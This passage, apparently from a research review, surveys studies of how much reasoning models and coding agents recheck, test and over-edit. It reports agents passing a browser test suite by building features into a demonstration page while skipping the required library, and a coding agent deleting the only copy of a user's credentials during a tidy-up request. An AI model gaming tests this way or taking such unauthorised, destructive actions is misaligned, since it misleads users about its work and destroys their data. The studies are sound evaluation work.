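To validate the labels, a human expert independently classified 1,000 of the reflective steps. The expert and GPT-5 agreed on 88.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure that discounts agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect). In 89 of the 113 disagreements, GPT-5 had marked the step as impossible to classify. By the expert's labels, 428 of 482 rechecks (89%) were confirmatory, well within the reported range. This was a good test of how GPT-5 sorted reflective steps, but not of whether it had overlooked any, because the sample contained only those it had already found.

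Under GPT-5's instructions, a recheck also counted as "confirmatory" if it missed a real error, checked the wrong thing or introduced a new mistake. Some of the 85–95% were therefore failed attempts to check faulty work, and the figures don't show how many. A failed recheck is no more useful than a needless one, but to avoid it the model needs to check more accurately rather than less often.

The result also depends on the unit counted. For a later part of the study, GPT-5 labelled about 10,000 episodes from older competition problems, each made up of the sentence that started a recheck and the text around it. About 30% of the episodes found or corrected an error. This figure may be higher partly because an episode can contain several steps that confirm something before one that exposes a mistake.

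### What happens when rechecks are suppressed

Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks to measure how much accuracy would suffer without them, which a count of confirmations can't show. They trained a small classifier to detect sentences that begin a recheck. When it found one, the system inserted a line telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should proceed. The line had to be firm because after a weaker "No need to check" the model sometimes started another recheck.

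In one condition, the researchers suppressed every recheck that the classifier detected. In the other, they first looked up the 30 most similar episodes in their collection and suppressed the recheck only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. They tested three models on five benchmarks and compared both conditions with the same models running normally. The average changes were:

| Model | Accuracy, all suppressed | Length, all suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Length, selective |
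|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the rechecks clearly did some good. With selective suppression, accuracy rose in six combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The small average gains for two models could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say that accuracy barely changed.

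According to the paper's abstract, the method cuts tokens by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy. That figure matches the result for Qwen3-8B on MATH500 when every detected recheck was suppressed, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points in that test. With selective suppression, the same model used 16.8% fewer tokens on MATH500, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

Long and colleagues also reproduce results from Kang and colleagues, who in 2025 tried the blunter method of cutting off the reasoning as soon as the model had produced a first candidate answer. This shortened the text by about 30% but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The cutoff removes rethinks as well as rechecks, and a model may need a rethink to abandon a wrong approach.

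### Why two measures of redundancy disagree

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) studied redundancy in a different kind of task, graph problems, in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. A graph here is a network of points (nodes) joined by links. They took 2,700 graphs, each with 8 to 160 nodes, from real networks such as academic collaborations and airline routes. They set models nine tasks, such as finding the node with the most links or the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every node.

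Outcome efficiency is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total number of tokens. A value of 0.9 means that 10% of the text follows the first correct answer. QwQ-32B averaged above 0.88 on every graph task, so by this measure it wasted few tokens on them. Its average was lower on maths problems.

Yet the researchers also split the same model's text at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", and another language model labeled a large share of the pieces as self-verification. In most cases, fewer than 30% of these checks correctly identified an earlier error. The researchers concluded that frequent but ineffective checking was the main cause of overlong reasoning on these tasks.

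Both results can be true of one answer. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and first states the correct answer at token 9,000, after spending 4,000 tokens rechecking intermediate results that were all right. Outcome efficiency is 0.9, although 40% of the text was confirmatory rechecking. The measure counts everything before the first correct answer as useful because it was designed to detect models that keep writing after reaching the correct answer. Labelling each recheck finds redundancy anywhere in the text, but someone has to judge what each passage was for.

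Measuring outcome efficiency also requires an answer key, which the model doesn't have. A person with the key can see that everything after the first correct answer was unnecessary. If the model always stopped at its first answer, it would write less but lose the chance to correct that answer when it was wrong. The measure doesn't include this loss because it leaves out responses that never contain a correct answer.

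Zhang and colleagues may be too harsh in calling the checks ineffective, because their percentage counts a recheck as a failure even when there was no error to find.

The models' poor memory for the graphs suggests a better reason to doubt the rechecks. On some types of task, misremembering the graph accounted for more than 21% of Qwen3-32B's errors, and a model that rereads its own faulty account is likely to repeat the mistake. Running code avoids much of this problem. Without tools, Qwen3-32B never found the connecting set of links with the lowest total weight in graphs of 81–120 nodes, even with several attempts. When told to write and run a program, it succeeded on 97% of these graphs. Coding agents can also run programs, so their checks may be more useful than the low success rate of purely written rechecks suggests.

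### When rechecking is worth the cost

Rechecking can be worthwhile even if only one recheck in ten fixes an error. In the suppression results, Qwen3-8B used an average of 11,361 tokens per problem normally and 10,071 with every detected recheck suppressed. The rechecks therefore used 1,290 tokens per problem and added 1.39 correct answers per hundred problems, or about 93,000 tokens for each extra correct answer. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, each extra correct answer costs about nine cents. Anyone who would lose more than that from a wrong answer is better off keeping all the rechecks than dropping them all.

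Selective suppression is a better tradeoff than either alternative. It kept about 315 of the 1,290 tokens and, as far as the experiment could detect, all of the benefit. Most of the tokens used on rechecks were therefore excess in the strict sense, since the system could predict from past cases which rechecks were unlikely to help. The model may not have had that information while working.

The value of rechecking also seems to depend on how hard the problem is. Averaged over the three models, suppressing every recheck cut the text by about 11% and accuracy by 2.4 points on AIME, and cut the text by 19% and accuracy by 1.8 points on MATH500. Each percentage point of text removed lowered accuracy more than twice as much on the harder AIME problems. The samples are small (each year of AIME has only 30 problems), but the direction is expected, because models make more mistakes on hard problems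 and there are more for a recheck to catch.

The models didn't adjust their checking to match. For all four models in the labelling study, MATH500 had the highest proportion of reflective steps, and rechecks made up a larger share of reflection on easier problems. This is consistent with how GRPO works: when a model always gets a question right, all the advantages are zero, so nothing discourages surplus checks. It could equally come from habits the models had before this training.

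Comparing answers from the same model makes reflection look less useful. Liu, Chen and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. A model may reflect more when its work has already gone wrong, so this doesn't prove that reflection was useless. The suppression experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which rechecks to stop.

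### Does the reward cause the checking?

Checking often becomes more common during training. *SRPO* (2025) describes a training run that showed little checking or reflection at the start and increasingly more later. But a single run isn't enough to tell whether the reward caused the increase, because other things also change as a model learns.

The behaviour sometimes appears before a model is trained with the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, so training may have strengthened an existing tendency.

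In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the R1-Zero recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which it combines numbers such as 20, 14 and 40 to reach a target such as 28. The trained model listed attempts and marked each one as working or not. Switching off as few as three attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text into the current step) disabled this checking. Similar components were already present before the training. The checks are essential in this puzzle because the model has to compare each result with the target to detect a solution.

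The same reward for correct answers can lead to more checking or less, depending on the training problems and on how the model generates its training answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) counted answers containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". These became more common late in training when the researchers trained a small maths model on a single problem, but slightly less common when they trained it on about 1,200. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) used tiny models that could skip their verification steps. The amount of checking depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed when the models generated their training answers. At a standard setting, the models continued to skip most checks. The researchers concluded that training encourages reflection when the model can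 find extra reward by exploring.

Neither these comparisons nor the one between GRPO and Dr. GRPO varied the reward, and the latter tracked length, not rechecks. *REA-RL* (2025) comes closer, reporting how reflection changed when training rewarded shorter answers as well as accuracy. On easy problems, words that signal reflection became much rarer. This is good evidence that a reward for accuracy alone leaves in place checks that a small reward for brevity would remove, although it can't show whether the accuracy reward had produced them. Some of the lost checks would have been useful. In one example, the model planned a solution, made an error and never went back to find it.

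On hard problems, the model kept reflecting despite the pressure to be brief. The researchers attribute this to the model needing reflection on those problems to earn the accuracy reward. If so, a reward for correct answers sustains checking where it helps, and excess checking on easy problems persists because the reward doesn't penalize it.

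## Experiments that change what agents are told or required to check

Researchers can rarely retrain the models behind commercial agents, but they can change an agent's instructions, give it a test suite or require certain checks. They can then see whether the agent does more or less checking and whether its results improve.

### Asking for tests, or forbidding them

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Six models produced 3,000 of the runs under the standard prompt of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line. The prompt recommends trying edge cases in one sentence and otherwise leaves testing to the model.

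| Model | Tasks with new test files | Test files per such task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 3.5 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 3.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 3.7 | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still came close to the top. The other models' tests may still be useful, because the models differ in many other ways and a weaker one may need tests more. Comparing runs of the same model is also misleading. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, probably because hard tasks call for more testing.

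The number of test files is also a poor measure of checking. The researchers counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests, so they missed any checking that GPT-5.2 did with the project's existing tests or with short commands. Much of what they did count was not checking in the usual sense. The other five models' files contained about 8,800 assertions, which raise an error if a condition is false, and about 44,200 statements that print a value for the agent to read. For example, a file that prints what `kernS` returns for several inputs may help an agent find the bug before it has fixed anything.

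To see what the tests contributed, Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with different prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the advice on testing and prohibited new test files and scripts.

| Model | New test files | Tasks solved | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Output tokens |
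|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | required | 359 → 359 | +5.5% | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | required | 371 → 366 | −2.8% | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | prohibited | 317 → 304 | −35.4% | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | prohibited | 300 → 291 | lower | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in solved tasks is statistically significant. The changes in calls and tokens are significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro.

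GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as before, but it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Much of this change is probably chance, since an agent can take a different path each time it attempts a task. Kimi's result changed on 16% of the tasks where it wrote test files both times, which isn't far below the 21% for tasks where it stopped writing them.

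With this much noise, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit from testing. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from 6.4 percentage points worse without test files to 1.2 points better, and DeepSeek's runs from 5.8 worse to 2.2 better. Both models solved fewer tasks when they couldn't write tests, and the researchers don't claim that the agents were equally effective without them. DeepSeek's small overall drop may understate the loss. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. Some of that net loss may be regression to the mean, because DeepSeek improved on the tasks where it had written no tests the first time, and it had failed most of those.

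Kimi used about 334,000 extra tokens per task when it could write tests, and it solved 13 more tasks. If the drops are real, that is nearly 13 million tokens for each extra solution, and the figure for DeepSeek is about 12 million. At the price of one dollar per million tokens assumed earlier for reasoning models, an extra solution costs 12 or 13 dollars, which is cheap if a developer would otherwise spend an hour on the bug. If the drops are only noise, the extra tokens didn't help solve more tasks.

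The comparison is between some test files and none. Kimi wrote an average of 3.6 files when it wrote any, and the first file may have provided all the benefit. An experiment that allowed one file but not four would better test whether agents write too many test files.

Agents told to write tests complied more often than agents told not to. On tasks where they had written none before, GPT-5.2 wrote a test file 95% of the time when told to, and Gemini 3 Pro 97%. When told not to write tests, Kimi still wrote a test file on 30% of the tasks where it had done so before, and DeepSeek on 16%. These figures come from different models, so the gap may reflect how well each follows instructions rather than a general difficulty in stopping.

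Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences solely to the prompts. They ran each condition only once per task, and for some models the original runs also used a different version of mini-SWE-agent or a different provider. This makes small differences in the number of solved tasks hard to interpret, but it seems unlikely to explain why Kimi's input tokens fell by half.

### Passing the tests without the library

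Agents can also neglect parts of a task when they have a good set of tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked agents to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts for web applications. The original uses the React programming framework, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular. The instructions required a reusable library of parts that other developers could combine in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out a single demonstration page.

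The researchers used GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They ran each model three times in each of three conditions, making 18 runs:

- In the condition without tests, the agent had to verify its own work and decide when to stop. The researchers scored the library afterwards with 222 browser tests.
- In the condition with a warning, the agent could run those 222 tests as often as it liked. It saw their names and whether each passed, but not their code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
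- In the condition without the warning, the agent could run the same tests. The instructions were to fix whatever failed and to stop once the tests passed and the work covered what the task required.

Agents without the tests built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. The tests they wrote themselves checked pieces of code in isolation and couldn't catch faults in how the table responded to a user in a browser. One agent considered a browser test, decided its existing tests were enough, and missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

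Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests and built a library that scored 161, much like the libraries built without access to them.

A browser test can only examine a component on a page, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration application that was supposed to use the library. The high scores were misleading because an agent could also pass by writing a feature directly into the demonstration, without using the library.

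Ma and colleagues looked for this in the code by auditing four features that have to keep track of something (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) in each of the 12 runs with access to the tests, for a total of 48 cases. In 28 cases, the demonstration used the library's version of the feature (or, in the run that never used the tests, the library contained a working version). In 12, the library had a version but the demonstration used its own copy. In the other eight, the library had no working version. The library's version of at least one feature was unused or missing in seven of the 12 runs, five of the six with GPT-5.5 and two of the six with Claude. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

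To confirm the audit, the researchers then replaced the library method that controlled each feature with one that did nothing, and reran the tests for that feature. The results stayed the same in all 12 cases where the audit had found an unused version. In three comparison cases where the demonstration did use the library, passes fell from 29 to 17 for column resizing, and from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27 in the two keyboard navigation cases. This is strong evidence that the demonstrations in the 12 cases passed without using the library's version of the feature.

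In these runs, the agents neglected reusability, which the tests didn't measure, and some wrote a second version of a feature that nothing used. Claude had written 10 or 11 test files in each run without the supplied tests, but neither model wrote any in the 12 runs with them. Claude instead ran the supplied suite between 35 and 114 times per run, and its runs took 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27. The reruns weren't necessarily excessive, since Claude may have changed the code between them. But the suite measured only the page, so rerunning it could not detect an unused library.

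The study had only 18 runs, all on one task, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. Part of the contrast also comes from the setup, because agents without the tests built no demonstration and so had no second place to put a feature. The audit also understated their problems in one case, recording none with keyboard navigation although the library had no code for moving with the arrow keys. Ma and colleagues argue that competent developers would know to test a library through a demonstration that uses it. That is a fair standard for judging the agents, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the tests from that of having to build a demonstration. A condition that required a demonstration but withheld the tests could separate the two.

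The warning may have helped Claude. None of its three runs with the warning had an unused or missing feature, compared with two of three without it. GPT-5.5 had the problem in two of three runs with the warning and all three without it. These samples are too small to establish an effect, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

### Sixteen agents and one faulty crystal

Requiring checks gives researchers more control than offering a test suite, but the checks still have to detect the right kind of mistake. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) had 16 agents each search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks for the best material for storing methane. These frameworks are porous crystals made of metal atoms and organic molecules. The agents simulated how much methane a crystal would release when the pressure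 dropped. All used Claude Opus 5 and the same software, and each had up to a week and $280.

Kim randomly assigned eight of 16 agents to work under seven enforced requirements, including a sanity check on each structure, random audits, and a recalculation of the main result from saved files. The other eight got the same scientific norms without enforcement.

All eight agents with enforced checks reproduced their main result, compared with one of the eight without (p = 0.001). Across five measures of careful work, the checked group totalled 19 instances and the unchecked group nine. Excluding reproduction, which was compulsory for the checked group, the totals were 11 and eight. The agents therefore did what Kim enforced but showed little sign of becoming more careful in general.

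Yet 15 of the 16 agents named the same defective entry as the best material. They calculated that it could deliver about 207 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre of crystal, compared with about 200 for the best valid material. The real crystal has negatively charged ions between its layers, but the people who prepared the database had removed them along with the solvent. The simulation therefore treated the empty space as room for methane. The one agent that avoided the mistake had never examined the entry.

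Repeating the calculation couldn't expose this fault because the agent used the same incomplete file again. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, the chance of detection, d, was close to zero. One agent reproduced the value with a new random seed and passed every audit. The reported values had a standard deviation of only 0.12, which also suggests that a rerun would have found few calculation errors.

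Some agents came closer to finding the real problem. At least ten noted something odd about the crystal, such as its low density or exposed copper atoms, but thought it explained the high capacity. One wrote its own chemistry check and correctly calculated that the copper atoms had a total charge of +8, but then balanced that charge with negative groups that weren't in the file.

Kim had planned to judge the quality of the conclusions by how many agents named a valid material. One of the eight checked agents did, and none of the unchecked agents did. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least five checked agents had named one. That was very unlikely because almost every agent was drawn to the same entry and the enforced checks didn't expose its defect. Kim concludes that the study had "essentially no power" to detect an improvement. Enforced checks might still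 improve conclusions in a project where the typical mistake is a faulty calculation, which a rerun can catch.

Kim also looked for signs that the checks had displaced exploration, recording whether each agent tried to disprove its own claim, explained why its leading material did well, modified any structures, and estimated its computing costs in advance. Across these four measures, the unchecked group had 17 instances and the checked group had ten (p = 0.14). If the checks had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Cost estimates, which are closer to planning than to exploration, account for three of the seven extra instances.

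The unchecked agents built 2,207 modified structures and the checked agents built 46. But one unchecked agent built 1,713 of the 2,207, so that total is weak evidence about the group as a whole. It is still plausible that the required checks displaced other work, because 12 of the 16 agents stopped when they reached the spending limit, and money spent on a rerun wasn't available for anything else. Establishing this would require more agents and a record of how much of each budget went on the required checks.

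### Checks that used up the steps

A similar trade-off appears in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), in which Li, Yang and colleagues analyse their own research agent on 40 tasks in artificial intelligence and language processing. For each task, the agent, which used a DeepSeek model, had to design and run an experiment and write a report. A second model scored the work with a rubric, a list of criteria judged one by one. A criterion was met only if the report, code and output files supported one another. There is good reason for this requirement, because a baseline that made up its research outputs scored about 25% on the benchmark.

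The agent satisfied 416 of the 507 criteria. Before finishing, it checked whether the claims in its report matched its code and files, which the scoring also required. Its records contain 82 verification steps and 188 attempts to end a run with its work verified, together about a quarter of all recorded steps. One run reached its 40-step limit while still going through rounds of verification, although its work satisfied all 12 of its criteria.

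The agent most often omitted repeated experiments and statistical tests, which were missing or incomplete in 16 of the 40 tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had too few steps left for these after verifying its existing work. Repeated experiments are also a form of checking, because they show whether a result depends on a lucky random seed. The agent could therefore verify that its report matched its files without finding out whether another run would give a similar result.

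A shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the number of steps had almost no correlation with the score (r = −0.01). The lowest-scoring run stopped after 13 steps with six of its 12 criteria unmet. In another run, the agent took 75 steps, including 22 for repairs and 16 attempts to finish, and still missed five criteria. The developers had no comparison version without the final checks, so they can't tell how many further experiments the checks displaced. They also can't tell whether the scoring caused the checks. Kim's random assignment is better evidence that a requirement changes what agents verify, but this account shows more clearly how the agents used their steps.

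### Leaving the permitted scope unstated

Some unrequested work is destructive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy up a directory with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that checked only whether the junk was gone would have counted this as a success.

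The researchers call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. An unrequested summary in the repository could meet that definition if one thinks a request to fix `kernS` doesn't implicitly allow it. But the benchmark scores agents on specific traps, such as deleting the credentials file, so it measures overstepping and provides little evidence about surplus documents.

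Qu and colleagues created 500 scenarios and recorded about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six underlying models. They wrote two versions of each prompt, which differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. In the paired comparison, Claude Code took an overeager action in 0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. The reported p-value is consistent with 13 cases out of 76, a fairly small sample, but every change was in the same direction. In the full benchmark, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model compared.

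The researchers see this as a measurement problem. When a prompt states the permitted scope, an agent can follow the text without inferring any limits, so the test no longer shows how well the agent would judge them on its own. For users, the result is encouraging, because a short statement prevented all the overstepping in the paired Claude Code scenarios.

The percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. Every scenario therefore gave agents a chance to overstep. To check the automatic scoring, the researchers had 50 runs labelled again. Agreement was good but not perfect (Cohen's kappa of 0.73), and the automatic scoring had caught every overeager run in the sample.

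### The same model in different surroundings

The software around a model made an even larger difference than the statement of scope. OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before it continues, took overeager actions in 0.2–4.5% of runs, while the other three products did so in 5.4–27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, and training can't explain that range because the model was the same. Someone who saw only the product with the highest rate might easily have blamed the model's reward for behaviour that another product largely prevented.

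Experiments that change a prompt also don't show why a model learned a behavior. Two models might both write test files on 97% of tasks, one because test files helped it earn a reward for correct patches and the other because it learned the habit from examples of human programming. If both mostly stop when told to, the experiment gives the same result for each. Kimi still writes test files on some tasks when told not to, which could be because rewards strengthened the habit or because Kimi doesn't reliably follow prohibitions.

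The runs with the Angular library come closer to the comparison Wang and Huang proposed, between an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. When agents had access to the tests, they paid less attention to qualities the tests didn't cover, as Wang and Huang's theory predicts. But nobody trained the models during these runs. The agents may have learned in earlier training to try to pass any tests they find, or they may have treated these tests as the most precise statement of what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues leave open whether training on test results shaped the behaviour.

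A visible score can therefore influence an agent's work within a single run, regardless of what its developer rewarded in training, so developers can reduce some side effects without retraining. They can hide a test suite until the end, prohibit new test files or state which changes the user permits. However, the results for Kimi and GPT-5.5 suggest that some agents will sometimes ignore such instructions.

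## What agents add to code: tests, documents and unneeded edits

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) looks for unneeded edits in the patches from 7,660 successful runs of GitHub Copilot CLI with 18 models. Of these runs, 6,728 were on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, mostly requests for new features. The study covers only the final patches, so it leaves out temporary tests that an agent wrote and then deleted.

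### Taking a patch apart

The analysis of each run has four steps:

1. A program replays the agent's recorded edits on the original files and notes which step wrote each line.
2. It splits the final patch into blocks. A block is a group of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block.
3. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labels the purpose of the step that last changed each block, unless a simple rule already settles it.
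4. The program undoes one block, leaves the rest of the patch in place and reruns the task tests. If they now fail, the block was needed.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up bug. The function `parse_date` should return nothing when it receives an empty string, but it raises an error. The agent reproduces the error with a script, makes four changes and deletes the script. The task's test checks only the empty-string case.

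| Block in the final patch | Purpose of the step | Tests without this block |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the type of the input | Trying out an idea | Pass |
| Line that logs debugging information | Trying out an idea | Pass |
| Fix for the empty string | Fixing | Fail |
| New name for a local variable | Refining the fix | Pass |

One of the four blocks is needed, so the patch has a necessity of 25%. The other three are unneeded edits, although a maintainer might want to keep the type check.

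Undoing blocks one at a time can misidentify which ones are needed. If two blocks each prevent the same crash, the tests still pass when either one is undone, so both count as unneeded even though one has to stay. If a patch contains an unneeded helper function and a line that calls it, undoing only the helper breaks the call, so the helper counts as needed.

The method also can't grade an agent's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, because the benchmark's script ignores them, so Goel and colleagues calculate necessity from code alone. They count every test edit, and every other block that the task tests don't need, as an "extra edit". The `kernS` patch would have five extra edits (its four test files and its summary) even if all its code were necessary.

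### Larger patches, mostly because of tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. This ratio is inflated because it counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

The extra edits differed between the two benchmarks:

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
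|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Comments, formatting and other | 5% | 4% |

DeepSWE patches have about six times as many blocks, so there is more code that the tests may not cover. The documentation category includes changelogs, which many projects expect contributors to update. The researchers didn't assess whether the documentation was useful, so the 13% doesn't show that agents write too much of it.

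Models also differed widely in how often they added tests. GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its patches for SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367.

Average necessity was 88.7% for the agents' code and 86.4% for the developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, average necessity was 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

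These averages are high partly because a patch with only one code block automatically scores 100%, and half of the developers' patches had only one. Among patches with several blocks, necessity was about 75% for agents and 73% for developers. When all the blocks are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'. Judged by the task tests, agents did at least as well as the developers, whose changes the projects had accepted.

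The developers' figures also show that "unneeded" code, meaning code the task tests don't require, can still be useful. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches, the tests required only about half of the developers' code.

### A stricter check reverses the comparison

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts, called probes, that ran the changed code on inputs beyond those in the task tests. In the `parse_date` example, a probe might pass the function a number instead of a string. The researchers ran each probe on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block being examined, and the developers' version.

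They probed 3,559 unneeded code blocks from SWE-bench Verified. Undoing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. The developers' version then shows which behaviour the project had chosen:

| Result of the probes | Share of unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| Developers' version behaves like the patch with the block | 35.5% |
| Developers' version behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
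| Developers' version matches neither, or the evidence is mixed | 8.5% |
| No difference in behaviour found | 11.5% |

About a third of the blocks were therefore probably part of a proper fix that the task tests didn't cover. Nearly half made a change that the developers hadn't made, such as raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the bug report. These changes are a bigger concern than dead code because a reviewer can't safely skip them. The shares depend on the probes. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 388 of the blocks and found a change in behaviour in 81%, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

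The researchers then recalculated necessity, also counting a block as needed if it made the same change in behaviour as the developers' patch. This stricter standard for calling code unneeded put agents behind:

| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the task tests require | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Also code that behaves as the developers' patch does | 92.5% | 97.0% |
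| Also code that changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The middle row is unfair to agents. A developer's block counted as needed if it changed behaviour at all, because it always behaves as the developers' patch does. An agent's block also had to make the same change as that patch. Agents' code therefore counted as unneeded if it handled an unusual input sensibly but differently from the patch, while developers' own unrequested changes to behaviour counted as needed.

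The last row applies one rule to both groups, and agents do slightly better. But the rule is very lenient, accepting harmful changes as well as useful ones, so the study doesn't establish whether agents or developers write more surplus code. It gives much stronger evidence that agents often make changes in behaviour that the accepted fix did not include. No human has labelled the blocks, so it is still unknown whether reviewers would want those changes removed.

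### What the added tests catch

Tests made up most of the extra edits, so their usefulness matters. Goel and colleagues measured it with mutation testing, which involves adding a small fault to the code, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and checking whether any test fails. They added 1,962 such faults to the agents' patched code on 271 tasks.

The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files and 77.1% for the official task tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults (5.2% of the total) that the task tests missed.

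In ordinary use, a bug fix has no official tests until somebody writes them. An agent's tests may then be the only ones that cover the new code, so they shouldn't all be treated as excess. The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the faults in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code, where a reviewer most needs help.

The results don't show how many tests were worth having, because the researchers didn't remove an agent's tests one by one to see whether fewer would have caught the same faults, and they didn't measure how much work it would take to maintain them. Only 8.7% of the patches with tests came from a run in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. Without that sequence, the agent has less evidence that the test detects the original bug, though the test may still catch later bugs.

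### Too many tests, or too few?

An agent can write many tests and still miss an obvious failure. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write tests for existing software in 90 tasks. The tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that did nothing. A language model also checked whether the tests covered every case on a list written by experts.

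One task involved a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it on two messages that had already been read, checking that it returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. The broken code was a stub that returned 0 and did nothing, so it passed these tests. The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read, which the stub couldn't do.

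Raghavendra and colleagues found that better models wrote fewer and more precise tests. This is partly because they designed their grading to penalise unrelated tests, which would still pass after a stub replaced the relevant code. The finding supports judging tests by what they detect, but it doesn't show that better models write fewer tests in general.

When the task is to test a whole program, agents often write too few tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs, given a detailed description of each program but no working copy. The researchers then ran the suites on faulty versions of the programs, an average of 74 per program, each breaking one requirement.

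Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 55.5% of the faults, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 37.7%. Opus wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, but Sol wrote roughly a fifth as many as the reference suites. About 95% of both models' tests passed on the correct program, so the main weakness was what the tests left out. For example, a faulty version of one program ignored the second file when searching several at once. Opus's suite exposed the fault by testing a search of two files, which Sol's suite missed because it only tested searches of one.

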